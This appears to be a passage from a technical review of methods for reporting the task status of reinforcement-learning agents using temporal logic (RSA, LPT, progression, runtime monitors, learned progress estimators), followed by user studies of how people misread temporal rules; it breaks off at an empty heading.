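The user of Interactive RSA supplies very little because other people have already made decisions for her, including how to word the rules. The Minecraft rules show how much depends on that wording. Brindise and colleagues describe the first four as game mechanics, which the game itself enforces, but an agent can violate the planks, wooden-pickaxe and stone-pickaxe rules without breaking any law of the game. These rules use "until", which requires its second part to happen eventually, so an agent that wanders around for the whole episode without gathering anything would violate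 them at every step. "Weak until" would have avoided this because it also accepts that the second part never happens. The crafting-table rule already avoids it by using "release", which, as the paper defines it, allows the agent to go without a pickaxe forever.

The rules may have been meant as milestones. "Until" suits that purpose because each rule is finished when the agent gets the next item it needs. In that case, "violated" means that the agent missed a milestone, but a user who mistakes the rules for the environment's mechanics will suspect the agent of cheating.

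Depth determines how much the user has to read. If we count only the two kinds of plank that the paper names, the five Minecraft rules produce 5 statuses at depth 0, 14 at depth 1, 24 at depth 2 and 26 at depth 3. At depth 0, the answer for step 600 lists three inactive rules and two active ones, which doesn't show what the agent is missing. The missing cobblestone first appears at depth 2. Depth 3 prints every part of the rules as given, so the depth setting didn't filter anything out in this demonstration.

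The published figure is much shorter, with only 11 of at least 26 statuses for step 600, which the researchers call "selected results". The selection follows no obvious consistent principle. At step 600 the figure expands the stone-pickaxe rule but not the ore goal, although both are active. At step 550 it expands only the planks rule, which is already done. The answers that the paper presents as easy to read therefore depend partly on human judgement. A program could follow a simple policy, such as expanding only the active rules and the most recently completed one, but the paper does not propose or test such a policy.

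The algorithm prints one formulaic line per rule part, which gives its status, the starting point and the chosen moment. The figure instead arranges the parts as small trees with a letter for each status, and adds remarks in ordinary English such as "No stone" and "Insufficient supplies for stone pickaxe". Nothing in the published algorithm produces such remarks, so people presumably wrote them. They are the easiest part of the figure to understand. A tree shows which missing item holds up which task, and a sentence can tell the user what that means. Generating the sentence automatically would require a phrase for each label and each status, and somebody would have to check that the phrase for a "violated" cobblestone does not sound like a failure.

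A list of the agent's inventory might have been nearly as useful. At step 600, it would also have shown a wooden pickaxe, a stick and no cobblestone. The status answer adds that the agent still needs cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe, which helps a newcomer to the game more than an experienced player. The paper doesn't compare the status answer with an inventory list.

### Treasure Hunt during training

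The second demonstration, meant for developers, follows one small agent through its training and uses statuses to explain changes in its reward. Brindise and colleagues trained the agent on Treasure Hunt, the game with the key, the door and the chest. They saved a copy of the agent after every training iteration and had each copy play 100 episodes. The reward improved notably at iterations 20 and 45, but the reward curve alone doesn't show what the agent had learned.

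For each copy, the researchers plotted the proportion of episodes that satisfied each of the rules "eventually key", "eventually door open" and "eventually treasure chest", and the average step at which the copy satisfied them. The agent began opening the door at iteration 20, which fits the first rise in reward, and did so more consistently up to iteration 40. It first reached the chest at iteration 24 and did so more often after iteration 35.

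RSA is more complex than these three rules require. "Eventually door open" is satisfied at the first step where the door is open, so a program that records the first occurrence of each label would produce the same plot. Statuses are more useful when one event is supposed to follow another, as in "always, if has key then eventually door open". This rule as a whole is either active throughout or violated throughout, so the researchers devised a *global trigger heuristic* to find the interesting moments within it.

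The heuristic applies to rules of the form "always, if A then B". The rule is triggered at the first step where A is true. The program then evaluates B from that step, and the rule is done at the first step where B is satisfied or inactive. If the agent picks up the key at step 8 and opens the door at step 15, the rule is triggered at 8 and done at 15. The formal definition covers only episodes that satisfy the rule, but the plots also mark the trigger in episodes that end in violation.

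In the muddy yard example, the heuristic would start from the trigger and evaluate "do not go inside until wiping off" from step 2, so the part would still be active at step 3, as it should be. Interactive RSA doesn't use the heuristic, although both come from the same paper. The heuristic records only the first trigger, however. If a robot's battery runs low twice in an episode, the plot shows how long the robot took to deal with the first occasion but not the second.

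At iteration 20, the researchers examined 25 episodes. In four, the agent never reached the key, so the rule did not trigger. It triggered in the other 21, but the agent went on to open the door in only one of those, at step 24. A developer can conclude that finding the key is no longer the main difficulty and that the agent mostly fails between the key and the door.

At iteration 40, the agent completed the key-and-door task in 11 of 25 episodes. In seven of those 11, it got from the key to the door in at most ten steps, which suggests that it had learned a fairly direct route. If the 25 episodes are a fair sample in each case, two equally good copies of the agent would differ this much in only about two of every thousand comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement. Eleven successes in 25 episodes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about a quarter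 and two thirds. The result concerns one agent in one small game, so it does not establish that other agents learn the task in the same order.

In iteration 32, the agent reached the chest earlier on average than it opened the door, although the chest is behind the door, because the two averages come from different sets of episodes. Across 100 episodes, the agent reached the chest in only two, both times around step 26. It opened the door in many more, mostly at step 25 or considerably later. The slow episodes raise the average for the door but don't count towards the average for the chest, because the agent never reached the chest in them.

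As a hypothetical example, suppose the door opens at steps 24 and 25 in two fast episodes, which both reach the chest at step 26. In 30 slow episodes, the door opens at step 40 and the agent never reaches the chest. The average is then about 39 for the door and 26 for the chest, even though the door always opens first. A developer who relied on these averages might have looked for a hole in the wall that let the agent reach the chest without opening the door. The researchers resolved the puzzle by plotting the individual episodes.

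### The missing test with users

Brindise and colleagues chose the game and the rules for both demonstrations, and for Minecraft they also chose the moments. Three of the five Minecraft moments, steps 450, 550 and 600, come eight to ten steps after the agent completed a rule, so the answer at each one includes something new. None of the five comes from the last 2,400 steps of the episode, in which the agent found its ore. A user who picked moments without knowing the episode would probably get less interesting answers, and one who asked twice between steps 600 and 885 might well get the same answer both times.

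No users took part in the demonstrations. The researchers write that Interactive RSA is "very well suited for users observing an agent at runtime", but in their conclusion they leave its practical usefulness to further study. The evidence that it helps developers is somewhat stronger, since in Treasure Hunt the researchers used the statuses to explain a reward curve and resolve an apparent contradiction. But they had invented the method themselves, and nobody measured whether another developer would have solved the problem faster with statuses than with a simple log of events.

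The later work does not appear to fill this gap. *Local and diverse explanations for autonomous systems* (Brindise, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, brings together RSA, its live counterpart and a method called Diverse Near-Optimal Alternatives. The last method finds several near-optimal policies that lead to distinct courses of action, so it shows a person the agent's options rather than the status of its tasks. The dissertation's abstract mentions demonstrations in simulated environments but no test with people. Brindise is motivated partly by the concern that people may ignore even a well-trained agent during cooperative tasks if they are unsure of its intent or reasoning. A status contains neither, so it would take an experiment to find out whether it makes people less likely to ignore the agent.

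In their 2026 paper on live tracking, Brindise and colleagues set out a theoretical basis and deliberately leave extensive experiments for later. They mainly propose uses in training, such as rewarding progress through a task or encouraging an agent to find different ways of completing it. In those uses, another program would receive the statuses, so there would be no need to explain what "violated" means.

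## Status while the episode is still running

Rule Status Assessment (RSA) works in hindsight, so someone watching a live agent can't use it. A live method needs a third value besides true and false, for goals that the agent has not met but still could meet.

### True, false and open

In *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (LPT), Brindise and colleagues define three values by considering how the episode could go on. A continuation consists of the trace so far followed by any further label sets, or by none if the episode stops now. Evaluated from a given starting point, a rule or part of a rule is

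- *true* only if every continuation satisfies it;
- *false* only if no continuation satisfies it;
- *open* otherwise.

Under this definition, a goal such as "eventually door open" becomes true when the door opens, but it cannot become false before the end, because the door might still open at the last step. A constraint such as "battery always above 10%" becomes false when the battery drops to 10% or lower, but it cannot become true before the end. Once a value is true or false, it stays that way. At the last step, the program evaluates everything still open on the complete trace, so a finished episode has no open values.

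This removes the odd effects of hindsight. Under LPT, the status of "eventually door open" is "open" through step 2 in both five-step episodes from the discussion of RSA. The statuses first differ at step 3, when the door opens in one episode and stays shut in the other. In the unsuccessful episode, the goal becomes false only at step 4, when time runs out.

The three values do not match RSA's four statuses one for one. "Open" roughly corresponds to "active", but "true" covers both a completed task and a conditional task whose condition was not met. For example, "if has key, then eventually door open" is true from any step at which the agent has no key. To tell the two cases apart, the user has to check whether "has key" is true.

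### The tracking vector

LPT splits a rule into the same kind of tree as RSA does. For every node, it keeps a *tracking vector* with one entry per time step. The entry for step t is the node's value with t as the starting point, which is 1 for true, 0 for false and −1 for open. In LPT, the chosen moment is always the present.

Brindise and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to collect two keys in any order. The rule is "eventually key A and eventually key B". Its tree has five nodes: the whole rule, the two goals, and the labels "key A" and "key B".

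At step 0, the agent has neither key, so both labels are 0. The agent may still collect either key, so both goals are −1. The module for "and" gives 1 if both parts are 1 and 0 if at least one part is 0. Neither condition holds here, so the whole rule is −1.

Nothing changes at step 1. At step 2, the agent takes key A, and the program updates the vectors from the labels upwards.

| Node | Vector at step 0 | Vector at step 2 | Shortened |
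|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Eventually key A | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Eventually key B | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |
| Key A | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Key B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The entries of "eventually key A" for steps 0 and 1 also change, because taking the key at step 2 fulfils the goal starting from those steps. The label "key A" stays 0 for both steps, since the agent did not have the key then.

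The last column merges consecutive repeated values. The list of these shortened vectors is the *signature* of the episode so far, [[−1], [1], [−1], [0, 1], [0]]. If the agent takes key B first, the signature is [[−1], [−1], [1], [0], [0, 1]]. The table and the signatures omit steps that have not happened yet, as the published example does, although by the formal definition these steps would have open entries. A program can use signatures to compare episodes regardless of how long each event took.

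Brindise and colleagues write that merging preserves the order of events, but this holds only within a single node. Suppose the agent takes key B at step 5 and both labels stay true. The vector for key A is then 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the vector for key B is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Both shorten to 0, 1, and the other three nodes shorten to 1. An agent that took the keys in the opposite order would have the same signature. Finding out which key came first requires the full vectors or signatures from earlier in the episode.

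The full vectors can also show unfulfilled duties that Interactive RSA misses. In the muddy-yard example, Interactive RSA's answer for step 3 left out that the agent still had to wipe off the mud from step 2. At step 3, LPT's vector for the implication in that rule is 1, 1, −1, 1. The −1 is the entry for step 2, when the duty arose, and it becomes 1 when the agent wipes its feet. A program could find such duties by searching the vectors of implications for open entries.

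A display for end users can't show thousands of entries per node, so it would need a rule for choosing which to show. Brindise and colleagues don't propose one. For a goal that the agent has to meet only once, the entry for step 0 is the sensible choice. The entry for the present step can be misleading, because if "key A" is true only at the moment of pickup, "eventually key A" is open again one step later.

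Each update revisits every earlier step, so updates take longer as the episode proceeds. The paper's bound on the total work is 2^L · n² for an episode of n steps and a tree of depth L, which is of the same order as RSA's bound.

### When "open" hides a decided answer

No episode can satisfy a rule that joins a goal to its own negation, such as "eventually door open, and not eventually door open", so the correct value is false from the start. LPT reports this rule as open until the door opens or the episode ends, because the module for "and" receives only the values of the two parts, and both are −1. It received the same pair of values at the start of the two-key example, where the agent could still complete the whole rule. To distinguish the two cases, the module would have to compare the formulas themselves.

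Brindise and colleagues acknowledge this limit and accept it because their aim is tracking rather than formal verification. Few people would write a contradictory rule on purpose, but two people who each contribute requirements could produce one by accident.

A more practical problem is that the printed procedure for "until" can leave a broken rule marked as open. Suppose the rule is "door not open until has key" and the agent opens the door at step 2 without having had the key. The rule is then broken from step 0, and nothing later can repair it. But the procedure marks only the entry for step 2 as false, which gives the vector −1, −1, 0. The entry for step 0, which a user would normally consult, stays open until the end of the episode. The procedure for "release" has the same problem. A small change would fix it for "until". After finding a broken step, the program could go back through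 the preceding steps and mark them false for as long as the second part was false there.

Neither case contradicts the paper's main theorem, that LPT always assigns valid values, because the formal definition counts "open" as valid everywhere, even where the answer is already decided. A program that answered "open" to every question until the last step would also satisfy the theorem. The proof therefore shows that a user can trust "true" and "false", but not that LPT gives these answers promptly. The paper supports the method with small worked examples and a Python prototype. It has no large experiment measuring how often LPT answers "open" when the answer is already decided, and no test of how people interpret the word.

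### Rewriting the rule into what remains

In LTL progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza proposed in 2000, a program rewrites the rule after every step into the part that the agent still has to fulfil. The rewritten rule shows the task's status while the episode is running. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses progression to train agents that follow instructions written in LTL.

The rewriting follows a short list of equations. A label becomes "true" if it is in the current label set L and "false" if it is not. "Next A" becomes A. For "eventually", the equations give

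prog(L, eventually A) = prog(L, A) or eventually A.

In other words, either the current step begins to fulfil A, or the agent still has to fulfil A later.

Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a task, written "eventually (red and eventually green)", in which the agent must go to a red square and then to a green one. The agent might cross a green square first.

| Step | Agent is on | Remaining task after the step |
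|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | eventually (red and eventually green) |
| 1 | red | eventually green |
| 2 | neither | eventually green |
| 3 | green | true |

The green square at step 0 doesn't count because the agent has not been to red yet. At step 1, the equations produce "eventually green, or eventually (red and eventually green)". The program can drop the second half, since any episode that satisfies it also satisfies "eventually green". Without such simplification, the remaining task can become long and hard to read.

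The remaining task is the most direct answer for a user who wants to know what the agent still has to do. It is also more closely connected to the agent than a status is. In LTL2Action, the policy receives the remaining task as an input, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when the task becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false". The user can therefore read the same instruction the policy receives, though this does not prove that the agent's next move helps complete the task.

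Brindise and colleagues avoid progression because a single running list of what remains to be done obscures how the agent met earlier requirements. Once the agent has both keys, the remaining task is "true", whichever key it got first. Progression can also obscure current partial progress. At step 600 of the Minecraft episode, the agent had a stick but no cobblestone. One rule was "no stone pickaxe until cobblestone and stick". Progression leaves this rule unchanged, because the agent must have both items at the same step and could still lose the stick. The tracking vectors would show that "stick" is true at that step and "cobblestone" is false.

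### Verdicts from runtime verification

Software engineers dealt with the problem of the unknown future before researchers in explainable reinforcement learning did. In runtime verification, a small program called a monitor checks a running system against a rule. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts in nearly the same way as LPT: true if every continuation satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. But the paper uses the original LTL, in which continuations are endless, so there is no last step at which an inconclusive verdict must become true or false.

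Their monitor is a finite-state machine that changes state as each label set arrives and outputs the verdict attached to its current state. By construction, it gives a true or false verdict at the earliest possible step. One of their examples, that nothing bad may happen until an initialisation function has run, has the same form as the rule about the door and the key. If the bad event comes first, the monitor outputs "false" immediately, whereas LPT's printed procedure would leave the entry for step 0 open. A monitor for a goal joined by "and" to its own negation would output "false" before the agent acted.

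A monitor gives one verdict for the whole rule, which is less informative than a value for each part. A developer could build a separate monitor for every node of the tree, but turning rules into automata can take a lot of computation. The computation is often manageable, though. Bauer and colleagues found that almost all of the monitors for a collection of common real-world specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. Progression is another way to reach the same verdicts. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) give a computer-checked proof that progression is sound with respect to the three-valued definition, and complete up to finite traces.

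Some rules remain "inconclusive" however long the episode runs. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) discusses the requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. No finite trace can confirm this rule, because another request can always arrive, or refute it, because an acknowledgement can always follow. The rule "always, if has key then eventually door open" has the same form.

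For these cases they divide "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would be true if the trace ended now. In the successful five-step episode, the key-and-door rule is presumably true at step 0, when the agent has no key. It becomes presumably false at step 1, when the agent picks up the key, and presumably true again at step 3, when the door opens. So the verdict on the whole rule shows when the agent has something left to do. With RSA or LPT, the reader has to go down the tree to find this out.

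The names misleadingly suggest forecasts. A verdict of "presumably false" involves no estimate of what the agent will do, so an agent that always succeeds still gets "presumably false" on "eventually door open" until the door opens. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, proposes a monitor that does forecast, giving a probabilistic prediction with a confidence score. The method guarantees that the prediction is eventually correct, but this is little help to someone who has to decide at step 50 whether to intervene.

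Even exact verdicts can miss a failure that is obvious to a person. Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a small game with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room has a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green one. If the task is to go to blue and then green, an agent that enters the room with the red square can no longer succeed. The three-valued verdict is still "inconclusive", LPT still gives "open" and progression still lists green as something to do, because all three count continuations in which the agent walks through a locked door. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that counts only the continuations allowed by a model of the system. With an accurate model of the rooms, it could report the failure as soon as the door locked, but someone has to supply that model, which the other methods don't need.

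Missing observations cause a different kind of error. LPT treats any label absent from the label set as false, so a door that the camera can't see counts as shut. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including "unknown" for a rule that the monitor can never evaluate. For an agent that works from camera images, "unknown" would often be a better answer than "false".

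### Rules checked during a run in Minecraft

*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) checked temporal rules while an agent tried to mine a diamond in Minecraft. A language model chose high-level actions, such as crafting a pickaxe, and a separate program checked each action against the rules before the agent carried it out. One rule forbade crafting a wooden pickaxe when the agent already had one. If an action broke a rule, the program reported which one, and the language model had to choose again. A second language model wrote the rules after analyzing completed runs.

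The researchers tested two existing planning methods, SayCan and InnerMonologue, with and without these checks, in five runs each. SayCan never got as far as a wooden tool without the checks but found a diamond in all five runs with them. InnerMonologue found a diamond in four runs without the checks and five with them, and its failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. Five runs are too few to establish a difference between four successes and five, but SayCan's improvement is hard to attribute to luck.

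This shows that live rule checking can be useful in a long task, but not that it helps a person follow one. The language model received the verdicts, and the rules covered only whether the next action was allowed. Such rules hardly need an "open" value and don't show how much of the task the agent has completed.

Gokhale and colleagues wrote the labels for Minecraft by hand. A program generated the labels for a second set of 100 household tasks, where the most common cause of failure was that the labels couldn't express the rule well. For example, there are 24 correct ways to put four plates into four boxes, one in each, and a rule that uses labels for individual plates and boxes has to allow for all of them. LPT and the other logical methods would have the same problem.

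### Estimating the fraction done

Robotics researchers also train neural networks to estimate from camera images how much of a task is complete. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training requires many recordings in which people have marked what was happening, but the network needs no labels or temporal rules while the robot is working.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot doing two tasks. In one task, the robot turned a parcel to expose its label and pushed the parcel away. In the other, it picked up a medicine bottle, showed its code to a camera and put it in a basket. People controlled the robot in most episodes. In 244 of the bottle episodes, a trained policy controlled it and a person corrected it when necessary. Annotators marked the stages of each task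 and the frames in which something went wrong, such as a dropped object.

The researchers turned these marks into a target for the network to learn. Each stage gets a fixed share of the whole task, and progress rises evenly through the stage. During an error, progress falls as fast as it had been rising, though never below zero. It then rises fast enough to reach the end of the stage on time. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames and an error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Progress rises to 0.35, falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.50 in the remaining 40 frames, at twice the original rate.

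The "fraction done" is partly a convention. An error lowers it by how long the error lasts, not by how much work it undoes, so a failed grasp and a dropped bottle count the same if they take equally long. The target also uses hindsight, because its even rise within a stage is calculated from when the stage ends. The trained network has to estimate that time from the images so far.

Their estimator, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images because different stages can look alike. It assigns probabilities to 201 possible values of progress. If an image could come from a point near 0.2 or near 0.8, averaging would give 0.5, which fits neither. REMORA instead picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, the average error was 3.3 percentage points with this method and 6.0 with the median. On the parcel task, where mistakes were rare, the choice of method made almost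 no difference.

Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier estimator that they trained on the same targets.

| | REMORA, parcels | SARM, parcels | REMORA, bottles | SARM, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes (with mistakes) | 196 (1) | 196 (1) | 120 (25) | 120 (25) |
| Average error, percentage points | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Rank correlation with the target | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

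REMORA's estimates were much smoother than SARM's on both tasks, but they were clearly more accurate only on the parcels, where just one test episode contained a mistake. On the bottles, the difference in average error was small, and SARM was better at ranking moments by progress. These averages are also a poor measure of how well either estimator detects mistakes. Mistakes make up only about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle recordings, so an estimator could miss many of them and still score well.

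Every episode in the collection, including the 263 with mistakes, ends in success. The network has therefore never been given an example of a task that the robot failed to complete, and the results don't show what number it would output for one. The benchmark measures agreement with the constructed targets, so it also doesn't test whether an operator who watches the number would intervene at better moments.

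### Five answers about the same agent

The differences are easiest to compare at one moment. Suppose a user stops the two-key agent just after it has taken key A.

| Method | Answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LPT | "eventually key A" is true, "eventually key B" is open, the whole rule is open | labels and rules |
| Progression | "eventually key B" | labels, rules and a way to simplify formulas |
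| Three-valued monitor | inconclusive | labels and an automaton for each rule |
| Four-valued monitor | presumably false | labels and an automaton for each rule |
| Learned estimator | about 0.5, if the two keys usually take equally long | annotated recordings of the same task |

Of these, only LPT lists both what the agent has done and what is missing. Progression gives the shortest useful instruction to someone who might take over from the agent. The three-valued monitor is of little use at this moment, but it is the best choice for an alarm because it reports a broken rule at the first step where the trace proves the violation. The four-valued monitor also shows when something is outstanding, which helps most with recurring duties.

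Only the learned estimator can respond to what happens between two events. While the agent walks towards key B, gets stuck or turns back, no label changes, so all the logical answers stay the same, but the estimate can rise, level off or fall. A user who sees it fall would know that something may have gone wrong, but would have to look at the agent or one of the other answers to find out which task was affected.

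## Tests of whether people can read and write temporal rules

Every answer described so far, except the learned estimate of progress, refers to a rule, so a user who misreads the rule will misread its status. Suppose a display reports that the rule "no wooden pickaxe until planks" was violated in a Minecraft episode. A user who takes "until" in its everyday sense will conclude that the agent made a pickaxe too early. But the agent may never have got any planks, which also violates the rule.

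Brindise and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending Interactive RSA's automatic answers to users who already know the LTL rules. Several experiments have measured how well people read such rules, with and without training. None of them showed participants a status, so their findings apply here only to the extent that the experimental tasks resemble reading one.

### Asking for clips through menus

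ASQ-IT is a system that keeps the logic out of the user's sight. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built it for people who want to see clips of an agent doing something in particular. The user fills in drop-down menus for the start of the clip, the end of the clip and a constraint on what happens in between. In a driving simulator with four lanes, she might choose lane 1 for the start and lane 4 for the end, and require the agent's car to stay behind another car throughout. The program turns her choices into an LTLf formula:

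(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4).

It then searches a library of recorded episodes. It reads each episode forwards until it reaches a step where a matching clip could end, then backwards to find where that clip begins. As with a status display, someone who knows the domain must define the labels. The menus for the driving simulator allow 30,000 different queries.

The researchers settled on menus after several pilot studies. At first, participants described in their own words what they wanted to see, but their requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer" in a version of the system for the game Frogger, were too vague for a program to process. The researchers then taught participants to fill in a template with text boxes. To describe a frog that crosses the river without turning back, a participant would enter "frog before river" as the start, "down" as a disallowed action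 and "frog above river" as the end. These queries were better defined, but people could still mistype them and the format took effort, so the final version offers only menus.

Even the designers of such a system can make mistakes when they write temporal logic. The paper translates the template as "start state → (no disallowed action until end state)". Any clip that begins in a different state satisfies this formula, because the condition of the implication is then false. The formulas behind the final menus fix this by using "and" instead of the implication. The paper also defines "until" more strictly than the standard definition does, requiring the first part to still be true at the step where the second becomes true. Under the standard definition, the lane-change query also accepts a clip in which the car is no longer behind anyone when it arrives in lane 4.

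Menus let designers correct such details without retraining users. An earlier version of *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) used a different formula for the constraint that something "changes" during the clip. The later formula explicitly requires the chosen end state to hold in the last frame. A user who picks "changes" from a menu doesn't need to know about the revision.

### The first study of ASQ-IT

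Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople online to test whether people without training in logic could use the menus. They excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. Training took about ten minutes and included short quizzes that participants had to answer correctly before continuing. Participants could also try the system before and during the test.

The test had six questions, two of each of three types: choosing the query that could have produced a clip, choosing the query that matched a description, and choosing the description that matched a query. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On four questions, about 90% of participants were right. For the other two, the only result given in the text is that participants did better than guessing, with p below 0.03. With 38 participants, about 40% correct would be enough to reach that p-value.

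Two kinds of confusion accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants mixed up positions, such as whether the agent was behind another car or had one behind it. Others misunderstood the constraint on the middle of the clip, most often by ignoring it. The second confusion matters for status displays because the constraint is the part of a query that most resembles a temporal rule. Choosing start and end lanes requires little more than describing two pictures. In one published example, all four options fit the start and end of the clip, so only the constraint could identify the right answer.

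Participants also rated the system on a seven-point scale. On three of the four effectiveness items, their ratings were significantly above the neutral value of 4. The paper calls the fourth result marginally significant but prints a p-value of 0.59, which is far from significant and may be a misprint for 0.059. Efficiency ratings were roughly neutral, with medians between 3 and 4 on the five items. Two of these items differed significantly from neutral, presumably downwards. Several participants asked for fewer options, but when asked what was missing, participants mostly wanted more, such as control over the agent's speed and its distance from other cars.

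The results show that most laypeople can learn to recognise simple temporal queries within half an hour. Participants chose from four options, so the test didn't measure whether they could write queries unaided. The questions that gave a query and asked for its description are the closest to reading a status, because someone reading a status also starts from a rule someone else wrote.

### Common misreadings of temporal operators

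People who study temporal logic make a surprising number of mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL at a colloquium and nobody in the audience spotted it, though they knew some LTL. The team ran four rounds of tests. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other, and a program favoured those that produced disagreement. The team then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud.

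When participants translated formulas into English, the 57 students got 23% of the answers wrong, the researchers 15%, and the 11 students 24%. Writing formulas was harder, with error rates of 47%, 28% and 47% respectively. The questions were selected to bring out misunderstandings, so error rates for ordinary rules may be lower. The mistakes are more informative than the rates, because several would lead a user to misread a status in a predictable way. The examples below apply these mistakes to rules from earlier sections.

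| Misreading | Rule and episode | Status in RSA | What the reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Until" does not require its second part to happen | "no wooden pickaxe until planks"; the agent never gets planks | violated | the agent made a pickaxe too early |
| "Until" requires its first part to stop being true | "door not open until has key"; the agent gets the key and leaves the door shut | satisfied when the agent gets the key | the door is open |
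| A missing "always" is implied | "if raining, stop"; it is dry at step 0, and at step 10 the car drives on in the rain | inactive at step 10 | the rule never applies in the rain, or the program is faulty |
| A missing "eventually" is implied | "cobblestone", evaluated from step 600; the agent gets some later | violated | the agent never gets any cobblestone |

The misreading of "until" in the first row was the most common when participants judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. It accounted for 29 wrong answers from the 57 students, nine from the 11 students and two from the researchers. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a presentation on teaching LTL, opens with the misreading in the second row. It shows the correct reading of "x until y" beside one in which x must also become false when y becomes true. ASQ-IT's printed definition requires the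 opposite, that x still be true when y becomes true.

Replacing symbols with English words doesn't necessarily help. One version of the course used a modelling language whose keyword for "next" is "after", so "after Red" means that the red light is on in the next state. Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as they would in English, and the program accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. The course later switched to "next_state", which seems to have helped.

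### Rules for episodes that end

The 2022 tests used infinite traces, but task statuses are based on LTLf, which uses finite traces. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested two classes of students, 40 people in all, who had attended lectures on LTLf, and 24 researchers, most or all of whom were attending a symposium on the subject. They also gave beginners on an engineering course two tests of ordinary LTL, one after the beginners had only read a textbook and the other after a lecture.

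| Wrong answers | Students trained in LTLf | Symposium researchers | Beginners in LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2–3% | 8% | 20–27% |
| Describing a formula in English | 16% | 20% | 39–48% |
| Writing a formula | 21–25% | 34% | 63–66% |

The researchers probably knew at least as much as the students, but they had no lecture immediately beforehand, only 11 claimed to know LTLf specifically, and they first saw the questions in a 15-minute slot at the symposium. A developer who checks a status display between other tasks is in a similar position.

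Some errors were about the end of the trace. One formula required every red state to be followed by a state without red and then by another red one. No finite trace in which the light comes on can satisfy it, because every red state requires another one two steps later, but seven people wrote that a trace needs at least three states to satisfy it. Given such a rule, RSA would report a violation for every episode in which the light came on, and a user who shared the misunderstanding would look for a fault in the agent.

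One task in the same study is close to what a user does with a "violated" status. Participants saw a formula and a trace that did not satisfy it, and had to explain why. When students answered in their own words, 4% of the explanations were wrong. In the multiple-choice version, 20% of the students' answers and 22% of the researchers' were wrong, but the test's designers attribute most of these errors to overlapping options. People trained in LTLf can therefore usually explain a violation if they can see both the rule and the trace. Explaining it is harder when a status display shows only the rule and the word "violated".

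### Checking whether a rule is good enough

People scored much lower in experiments where they had to decide whether a rule guarantees a good outcome. Siu, Leahy and Mann ran one such experiment in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) because researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal rules. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

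The study's 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods. Each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case consisted of a starting position and a set of rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can refer to numerical quantities and time windows. A rule might require an agent to reach the flag between steps 0 and 20, for example. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

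On average, they were right in 45% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have given about 50% on average, because half of the cases in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won. Participants did lean towards "valid", and were right more often than not about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A user's claim to be familiar with the rules is therefore a poor guide to whether she reads them correctly.

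In the follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules for a simpler game as either valid or invalid. One group just answered. A second group first had to draw routes as evidence, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the rules.

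| | Answer only | Draw routes | Draw routes, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and drawing routes took about twice as long. These averages leave out eight participants who had stopped making an effort. The overall score rose from 45% in the earlier experiment to 65%, but most of the increase may come from the change in the number of possible answers, because guessing would now give 50%.

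When a set of rules was invalid, participants who wrongly called it valid were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had not found the losing route that the rules also allowed. One participant used a more effective method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules left it any way to get caught.

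### Why the scores differ so much

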